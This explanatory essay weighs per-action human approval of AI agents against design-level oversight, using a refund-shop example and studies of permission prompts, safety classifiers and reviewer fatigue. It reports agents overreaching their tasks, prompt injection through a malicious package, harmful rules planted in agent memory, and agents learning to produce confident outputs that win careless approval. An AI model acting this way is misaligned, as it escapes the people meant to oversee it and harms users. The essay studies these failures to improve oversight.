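# Where humans should govern autonomous AI systems: reviewing each decision or overseeing the system's design

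## At what levels can a person govern an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it causes harm or is about to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity, assigned to someone, that aims to reduce the risks of a particular use far enough. They judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. People have supervised automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories for decades, and a large research literature describes how well they do it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

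Much of this thinking assumes a system that produces one output at a time, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, that a person can then review. This assumption fits AI agents badly, because they are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or making payments, with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that actions that matter very little individually may together do serious damage, and that having a person check every action would remove the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent. Checking only the overall pattern is also inadequate, because some harmful patterns become visible only after the harm has happened. The people in charge therefore have to choose whether to review each decision, oversee the limits within which the system acts, or combine the two.

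### A refund agent and the people around it

Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and has an AI agent handle them. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the returns policy, and pays or declines the refund. The shop can have a person govern the agent at several levels.

The shop could have a clerk approve every payment. The agent would prepare a refund, and no money would move until the clerk approved it. This is per-decision review, in which an action takes effect only after a person has approved it. It is a standard feature of software for building agents. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a toolkit in which a developer can mark a tool for cancelling a customer's order as needing approval. The agent's run then pauses until a person accepts or refuses. At thirty seconds a request, the shop's 2,000 approvals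 would take almost seventeen hours, slightly more than two clerks' working days.

Or the agent could pay customers by itself while a supervisor watches the payments on a screen. She can stop a payment that looks wrong or halt the agent altogether. If she does nothing, the payments go through.

A manager is less directly involved and may never see an individual payment. He writes a rule: the agent may pay up to €100 on its own, but must send anything larger, and any customer's third request in a month, to a person. Every few weeks he reads the record and changes the numbers if they have worked badly. The €100 is a threshold, the level of risk, value or uncertainty above which the system must block a case or escalate it, meaning send it to a person for a decision. *How to Build AI Agents*, Maginative's summary of OpenAI's guide for developers, mentions two possible triggers besides money, which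 are high-risk actions and an agent's repeated failure at its task. Any such rule will make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the rule lets through, such as a fraudulent refund of €80. A false alarm is a harmless action that the rule stops or escalates, such as an honest claim for a €150 coat. If the manager raises the cap, he should expect fewer false alarms and more misses, and if he lowers it, the reverse.

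A board above the manager decides whether the shop may use an agent for refunds at all. A public body could make the same decision for every shop in a country. The manager and the board exercise design-level oversight, which means that people control a system by setting its purposes, limits and escalation rules before it acts, and revising them after inspecting its record.

Real deployments tend to combine these arrangements. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests a baseline in which an agent reads data freely, needs one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and faces stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Applied literally, that baseline would require a person to review every refund, even one of €5, so it is closer to the clerk's role than the manager's. The same guidance also lets a reviewer approve a pattern of operation once, after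 which matching operations go ahead without her. A clerk who uses that option for "refunds under €20 on returned shoes" is writing a rule rather than deciding a case, though she may not notice that her job has changed.

The shop probably bought its agent from a software firm. Under EU law, the firm is the provider, meaning the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it. The shop is the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its own authority. The law gives them different duties. In practice, the shop's manager can also set only the limits that the provider's product allows.

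### Gates and switches

People usually describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who keeps supplying the labels a learning system requests and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator keeps the learning process going, but the hiring process would run just as well without the manager.

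One proposal defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role in the decision process. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without that person, who can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself. The proposal compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A clerk who must approve each refund is a gate, because no refund goes out without her. Where refunds go out by default, a supervisor who can block them is a switch, and in her absence the bad ones go out too.

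An older way of sorting such arrangements is a ten-step scale of automation, in which each step gives the machine somewhat more authority than the one below it. Engineers still use this scale, which goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux think they differ in kind, because an approval is a gate that holds the computer back until a person agrees, while a veto window is a switch that a person can use to stop it.

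The refund shop shows why they are right. Levels 5 and 6 could use the same screen, the same clerk and the same sixty seconds per case. But when the clerk is at lunch or distracted, refunds are delayed at level 5 and paid unchecked at level 6, which is a large difference for a single step on a scale.

A small technical setting can also turn one arrangement into the other. In separate guidance on approval workflows, AWS advises developers to add timeouts, so that a request nobody answers goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. The clerk remains a gate if the default is to hold the refund, but she becomes a switch if the default is to pay it, even though the button on her screen may still be labelled "approve".

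For Baum and Laux, a person who looks at a payment and deliberately leaves it alone is a gate if the payment requires her sign-off, however routine signing off has become. If her sign-off isn't required, they hold that her silence makes no causal difference to that payment. They still see value in her watching because she would have stopped a defective payment, and they count this readiness as much of effective oversight.

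Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Similarly, under the manager's rule, the shop's agent makes payments below €100 by default but must wait for a person to decide on larger ones. This form of escalation requires a human decision in the cases the manager picked out in advance, while the rest of the process runs without one.

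### Before, during and after the action

People on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes. A *synchronous* human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once, as the supervisor does at her screen. She would still be acting synchronously, with some latency, if the shop held each day's refunds until six o'clock and then released the ones she hadn't cancelled, because she could stop a payment before it took effect.

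An *asynchronous* human on the loop reviews the system's log periodically and corrects what the system does next. For example, a reviewer who reads the log on Friday and finds that the agent has been refunding delivery charges by mistake can stop the refunds from Monday, but those in the log have already been paid.

In the *anticipatory* mode, a person sets constraints, authorisations or other parameters before the system operates. The manager's cap is an example. The person asks whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable, as in the other two modes. Sometimes this is the only mode available. Emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes within legal limits still has some control over it.

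Every design choice constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from design by three features that must occur together. First, the person acts on a live decision process while the provider's system is in operation. Second, the constraint is meant for a particular deployment, not for the system's behaviour in general. Third, and most important to Baum and Laux, the person can inspect how the system has behaved and revise the constraint in response. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design. By this test, the software firm's decision to build its product on one language model rather than another is design if it is fixed for good, while the €100 cap that the shop's manager enters on a settings page is anticipatory control.

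The third feature matters most, but it is weaker than it first appears because it requires only that the manager *can* look and revise. A manager who set the cap two years ago and has not opened the log since would seem to meet it. He would not meet Baum and Laux's stricter definition of a human overseer, who must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. The board is harder to classify. It first gives permission before the agent has paid anybody, when there is no live process to correct, so on this account that permission looks more like design. If the board rereads the record each year and can withdraw the permission, that later power is corrective.

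Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by organisational layer. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual obligations. Their medical examples are a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a designer who watches for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy and eventually retrains it, and a hospital's compliance officer who can order the retraining. Different people hold these posts because each post requires different information and powers. The shop's supervisor can stop a payment but probably can't retrain the agent, and the engineer who can retrain it doesn't see the customers.

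### Being there is not enough

A causal definition can establish that a person is in the loop, but not that she is any use there. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a clerk who presses "approve" 2,000 times without reading is in the loop, though they are explicit that this does not amount to oversight. They also hold that oversight always implies a position on the loop, so even a careful clerk whose approval is required is part of the process and not an overseer of it. In everyday speech, a careful clerk's review counts as oversight, but the choice of word matters less than the worry that someone who has to act for the process to run is poorly placed to judge it from outside. If one person must both act in the process and oversee it, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent reviewer at another level, or building the system so that it shows where the person's judgement differs from an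 independent benchmark.

Two weaknesses of human reviewers come up throughout the debate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it warrants. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* says that people are naturally lazy and tend to accept passively what an automated system offers them. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate. A reviewer may suffer from both, but they have different remedies. Fewer requests would reduce fatigue but might not change the reviewer's trust in the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how often to ask for approval as an open research question, because too many prompts lead to mechanical approval, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step.

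Philosophers met the same difficulty in the debate over autonomous weapons. The first response to the prospect of machines selecting targets was to insist on a human in or on the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts how the literature came to see this as insufficient, particularly where a person has to supervise systems that work far faster and at a far larger scale than people can. The demand then became "meaningful human control", a phrase whose legal content remains contested. The most influential attempt to make it precise is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets out two necessary conditions.

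The first condition is *tracking*. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them, so that different reasons or facts would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the shop decides, out of fairness, that customers who received a broken item need not post it back. The refund agent's payments must then change to match. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A refund agent that had picked up on well-written complaints rather than broken goods could look just as accurate until a customer with a broken kettle sent a badly written complaint.

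The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The condition fails if the provider's engineers know the agent's limits but assume that the shop will catch its errors, while the shop's manager knows that complaints will come to him but overestimates the agent.

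Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time, so a manager who understands the agent and keeps its limits up to date may have more control than a clerk who approves every payment. This is a limited argument for moving oversight to the design. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a system can meet both and still serve a bad purpose. They also do not specify whose reasons a system should track. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, reject moving oversight to the design where lives are at stake, and hold that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack.

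The stakes of a single refund are low, and most shops will eventually stop approving each one. Someone then has to set the €100 cap on what the agent can refund without approval. The manager, the provider (through a factory setting) or a regulator could do this, and each would probably choose a different number. Someone with enough time and knowledge to disagree with the agent has to review refunds above the cap. Someone also has to be responsible when the agent wrongly pays 400 refunds of €80 that no employee saw. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She also questions the model, flags its suspect outputs and is responsible for the corrections. In the shop, these jobs could easily fall to different people, and the person held responsible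 for the €32,000 may have had no say in the cap.

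## Does approving each action catch the harmful ones?

Reviewing each decision protects the refund shop only if the clerk recognises bad refunds and refuses them. Some of the most direct measurements of how well people do this come from programming, because coding agents request permission so often. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and its permission prompts show her the command awaiting approval. If she approves a command carelessly, it can delete a database or send a password to a stranger.

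### One dangerous command per tester

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, describes a large test of such approvals. It explains why Anthropic was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default setting in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

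The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated classifier, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, and both caught 137. Both missed about 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
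| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed clearance from both the classifier and a person, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone, partly because people refused few commands and partly because they mostly refused ones the classifier had already stopped. Had their refusals been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they refused 6. Whatever led the classifier to pass a command seems to have made it look harmless to people too. This is a concern for anyone using a person as a backstop to an automated filter, since the person helps only by catching what the filter misses.

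People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but a difference between testers might too, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

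The 17% catch rate is more troubling than the decline. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, and fatigue can't explain that. On these numbers, an employer who cut the prompts to a handful per session could hope to raise the catch rate only from 5% to 17%.

### Problems with the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify a change to it, so the study's design deserves scrutiny. The design has gaps because the testers were not working on their own code and faced no consequences for a bad approval. A programmer guarding her company's customer database might read more closely than they did. She might also read less closely than a paid tester who knows that someone is watching, especially if she has a deadline. The rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

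More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifier blocks harmless commands. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% on this test but be useless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But that figure includes both correct and mistaken denials, so it can't establish either claim.

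The 89% also counts blocks, and a block does not necessarily prevent harm. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude may find a safer route or ask the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. So the user, whose attention was the original problem, is approving actions again just when the agent has repeatedly run into its limits. To allow some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. For the rest, the study did not test what people do when the agent asks for approval after a block.

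Claude Code usage data show that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks many of them do so by reflex. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approvals for coding agents, cites an earlier company figure of 93%. High approval rates don't by themselves show carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. People in the tester study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. This suggests some ability to recognize danger, though the comparison is loose because the groups are different. After 50 prompts, however, testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands, which is close to the rate at which users refuse prompts in general.

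The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. This is good evidence that they are willing to disagree with the agent when they have something to read and a reason to read it. It is weaker evidence that they would catch harm, since a plan contains more to dislike than a command does. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she wanted a different approach.

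In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in when an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers suggest that people supervise agents mainly to get the work they asked for, and give the safety of each step only their remaining attention.

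Many users skip review for at least some actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A policy of approving every action may therefore not be followed in practice.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with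 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level.

The losses here were real, unlike those in the tester study, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, so programmers who follow that advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval. That could produce a gap in harm even if the two modes were equally safe. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. A model did the grading, with no reported check against human graders. The comparison makes it harder to believe that manual approval was protecting people well, but it does not establish that the classifier more than halved the harm.

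The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, Anthropic's latest models let through an average of only 0.09% of attacks without such a safeguard, so most of the resistance must have come from the models themselves. The test also involved no human reviewers.

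Attacks designed to defeat the classifier succeeded more often. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks of this kind, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November 2026, so a user who wants to approve each action now has to opt in.

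### Independent evidence

Human reviewers did much better in the nearest independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the day's stated goals required and 7 that overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they could distinguish between the two, though they made both kinds of error.

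Three differences may explain why they did so much better than the 13.6% in the other study. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, with the recipient, the data or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing was routine and people had a reason to keep looking for problems, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session. The tester study is probably closer to daily work with an agent in how rarely problems appear.

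Approval in Yan's experiment did not always mean inattention, either. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post saying the user was travelling. Many presumably read about the call and thought it was a good idea. An outside observer can label as overreach an action that the person in charge would have been happy to request. The 59.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people notice that an action exceeds the task, because some will have noticed and approved it anyway.

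Another 44 participants had help from a model, which approved 8 required actions automatically and sent the remaining 10 actions to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 overreach actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. This shows that people can approve overreach even when a filter sends all of it to them for review. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, though the session was too short to show what fewer prompts would do for someone who sees hundreds. Filters can also miss overreach. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

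In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. These included internet access, which 36% often approved this way, and reading passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% did. Developers who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not clearly more careful with its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

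Developers who knew about the danger did not seem to review actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was because heavy users hear more such stories and also click through more prompts, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. These are self-reports from volunteers and cannot show that any particular approval was a mistake, but they cast doubt on whether a warning or a training video would fix the problem.

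Repeated approvals are also hard to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depend on the action's risk and scope, whether it fits the task, how familiar the person is with the agent, and where the agent is running. They therefore warn designers against treating a run of approvals as a stable preference, since it may only show that the person was tired. A "don't ask again" button treats even a single approval as a stable preference by applying it to later actions, even if the person gave it little thought.

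Older research on advisory algorithms suggests the same. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concluded from this research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that such policies require.

### The danger may not be on the screen

Even a reviewer who reads every word of an approval prompt may have no way of knowing what she is approving.

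*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines how agents treat the files on a user's computer. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a short, routine command to run a Python setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

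Willison describes an attack that exploits this. A malicious software package comes with instructions to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is also malicious and steals all the data it can reach. Even an alert programmer would approve the download, and Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop the attack. He looks instead for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone tricked the agents.

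*Shall We Approve?* tests the point with pairs of tasks, one dangerous and one safe. Both have the same request and the same command, but in the safe task the tool that the command calls is harmless. Approvers who read only the command's text cannot tell the two tasks apart, and in the paper's tests they blocked both alike. Predicting the command's effects before deciding reduced harm but not the blocking of safe tasks. The paper's own system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides based on the effects it observes. It reduced both harm and false blocking, and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe tasks.

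This remedy works only if there is a way to observe the effects before they become permanent. Software can often test a file change on a copy, but a payment to a customer or an email to a journalist is harder to test beforehand. The refund clerk has a milder version of the same problem. If her screen shows only "refund €80, damaged item", she cannot tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one, however careful she is. She needs the photograph, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims.

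### What overseeing does to the overseer

Approval can also fail more slowly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the *irony of automation*, an idea Bainbridge published in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and the less she knows about what is happening. She is then least prepared on the rare occasions when she has to step in. A refund clerk who has approved the agent's suggestions for two years may no longer remember how she used to judge a claim.

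Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. A person who approves an agent's actions has to follow a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has already done, and judge each request as an expert would, while trying to get her own work done. Automation bias encourages her to accept what the agent proposes. She is also more likely to agree with a recommendation if she sees it before forming her own view, an effect called anchoring. So she takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. This makes the 39% of rejected plans less reassuring, since even a careful reading of a plan does not reveal a later step that departs from it.

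Their most worrying argument concerns training. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, and may train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve anything that sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make the next reviewer less careful, and her approvals may be used in training too. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval as if it meant the work was correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

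The evidence for lost skill is suggestive. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI to help find precancerous lesions during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. But the study measured how well the doctors worked alone, not how well they would correct a faulty AI. Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues collect concerns chatbots, essay writing or people's own reports of disengagement. Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is a reasonable prediction about agents, but it still needs to be tested in a long-term study of people who supervise them.

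It also describes a loss of expertise, whereas the testers who dropped from 17% to 5% within a session had probably lost concentration. A night's sleep might restore concentration, but it won't restore the judgement of someone who hasn't done the job unaided for two years.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems:

- The software can require the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the agent's, or ask her at a high-stakes moment what assumption her approval depends on.
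- Developers can set limits within which the agent needs no approval, let machines check whatever needs no judgement, and show related changes together so that the reviewer can judge them as a unit.
- Employers can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. The dangerous command in the tester study was a planted error of this sort.
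- Reviewers can take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Employers can give the job to people who have the expertise for it and who gain nothing from approval, and can drop targets that reward speed.

The list of remedies draws on earlier research and includes several new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that a manager could use for other purposes. Some remedies also take more time. If recording her own view first raised the refund clerk's time per approval from thirty seconds to a minute, the shop's 2,000 daily approvals would take more than 33 hours. Remedies that demand more thought per case are therefore practical only alongside those that reduce the number of cases.

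Others object that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, or that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise an action while its plan is already running. Explanations can help, but they can also be wrong or increase unearned trust. These replies seem right about the task, but they do not rule out adaptation. The developers who now reject 39% of plans may already be focusing their effort where it is useful.

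### When reviewers do catch the errors

People do sometimes correct the systems they oversee. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that child-welfare call workers screening allegations of neglect followed a risk score less often when the score was wrong. The workers could compare the score with what the caller had told them, which was evidence from outside the system.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) later tested how well people overseeing an agent avoid manipulative website designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could let the recording run or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. For 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation, people avoided it more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They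 did so equally often for 4 kinds and less often for 2. The paper's text claims an improvement for 14, which is correct only if the ties count as improvements. For pre-ticked boxes and similar bad defaults, the avoidance rate rose from 33.3% to 80%.

The agent deserves some of the credit, because in an earlier part of the study, without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other 5. Those 5 are the better test of human review. Results on them ranged from 81.8% for trick questions to 25% for sites that make registration look compulsory when it isn't. Participants did well when they knew what a careful person would do and saw the agent do something else, such as accept terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They often stopped the task then, even if they hadn't identified the trick. They did badly when the manipulation looked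 like normal practice on the web.

Participants also noticed less when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. So a person can make a result safer while understanding less of what happened. That is acceptable for a purchase like bin bags, but it is a poor basis for asking them to explain the decision later.

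Reviewers were most successful in *VerificAgent* (2025), which studies agents that save lessons from past tasks as rules for future ones. In 60 trials, the experimenters tried to plant harmful rules in the agent's memory. Thirteen rules, including one that told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files, got past two layers of automated checks. Human reviewers then found and removed all 13. Thirteen is a small sample, but the result contrasts with the tester study, where people caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier had missed.

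Much of the difference probably arose because the reviewers were reading rules written in ordinary language, and the harm was visible in the words. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that action is necessary and has the power to act, and they add that the organisation must give her time. The reviewers of saved rules had the understanding and the power. A programmer asked to approve her sixtieth command of the afternoon can refuse it, but she often lacks the time or the information to know that she should. She would have a better chance of catching the harm by reviewing the rule that allowed the agent to delete old files than by reviewing each deletion that followed from it.

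## What do people decide when they govern the design?

Someone who reviews the rule that lets an agent delete old files, instead of approving each deletion, has to decide what the agent is for, what it may touch and when it must stop and ask, without knowing which cases will come up. Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight*. Baum and Laux had already listed it as one way of being on the loop, and Baum and colleagues ask what a person must do to exercise it. Their answer still includes watching and intervening, because the reviewer also decides in advance when a person steps in.

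### The five functions of a supervisor

Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-step scale of automation, divided the supervision of a machine into five functions. Baum and colleagues summarise them as planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the automatic action, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result how to do better. The refund shop's manager plans when he works out which claims the shop should pay, and teaches when he enters the €100 cap. His supervisor monitors by watching payments and intervenes by stopping one. The manager learns when he reads the record and finds the cap was too high.

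Monitoring and intervening have to happen while the agent is working, and an agent works too fast for a supervisor to do much of either without slowing it down. Planning and teaching take the same time however many payments the agent later makes, and learning can happen later. Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the supervisor's work to those three functions. She still intervenes, but mainly on occasions she chose in advance.

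Managers have long delegated to people in this way. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, whose ideal manager sets goals and constraints, stays out of the subordinate's way and assesses the results. But a new secretary also picks up the office's priorities from colleagues, and her boss can ask whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. Baum and colleagues think an AI agent can't be relied on to learn in either way, so the boss has to write down what a person would have picked up. This may slightly understate what current agents know, since a language model has presumably learned a good deal about what bosses value. But it hasn't worked in this particular office, and even if it can explain why something matters, it may not act accordingly.

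### The secretary agent and the students

The paper's main example is an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining low-priority requests and passing on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

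Over a working week, the agent declines several meeting requests for the group leader, each for a good reason: she already has a call then, she doesn't know the person, or the topic is marginal. But it disproportionately declines requests from students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. She considers mentoring a central part of her job and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she can't see it from any single refusal.

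Suppose she had approved every refusal herself. On Tuesday morning a student asks for half an hour that afternoon, and the agent proposes to say no because she is due to speak to a journalist. She rightly agrees. On Wednesday she agrees to turn down another student in favor of a collaborator. The testers who approved a dangerous command could have caught it by reading more carefully, but that would not help her, because each refusal is right on its own. By Thursday she might remember the earlier students and feel uneasy, but she would then be comparing actions rather than reviewing them one at a time.

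In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted reasons by their distance from the action, from narrow *proximal* reasons, such as a clash in Tuesday's diary, to broader *distal* ones, such as a plan, a value or the commitments of a role. In their example, a car that can drive itself may brake, merge and give way correctly but still fail a driver who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent likewise responds to the diary but neglects the mentoring. For Baum and colleagues, the tracking condition of meaningful human control covers distal reasons too, so the group leader has to state them before the agent starts, in a form that changes what it does.

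The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. For Baum and colleagues, they are the reasons that come with the overseer's roles. The group leader supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules, and has obligations to a funder. Much of what she would write follows from these roles. When they conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report, she has to choose. Their answer suits a single person with identifiable roles. Baum and colleagues explicitly set aside cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, so it only partly fits the refund shop, which has a manager and a board.

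### The four parts of a normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the document she writes a *normative agenda*. It sets out the conditions on which she delegates, and it has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes* are what the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first when two conflict. She might write that it should protect her research time, but that students come before the press.
- *Authorisation boundaries* fix which actions, tools, data and contacts are in scope. The agent might be free to decline meetings with strangers but not to send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
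- *Considerations* are the values, role commitments and institutional norms for the agent to weigh when no rule settles the case. One might be that a student who asks at short notice is often stuck.
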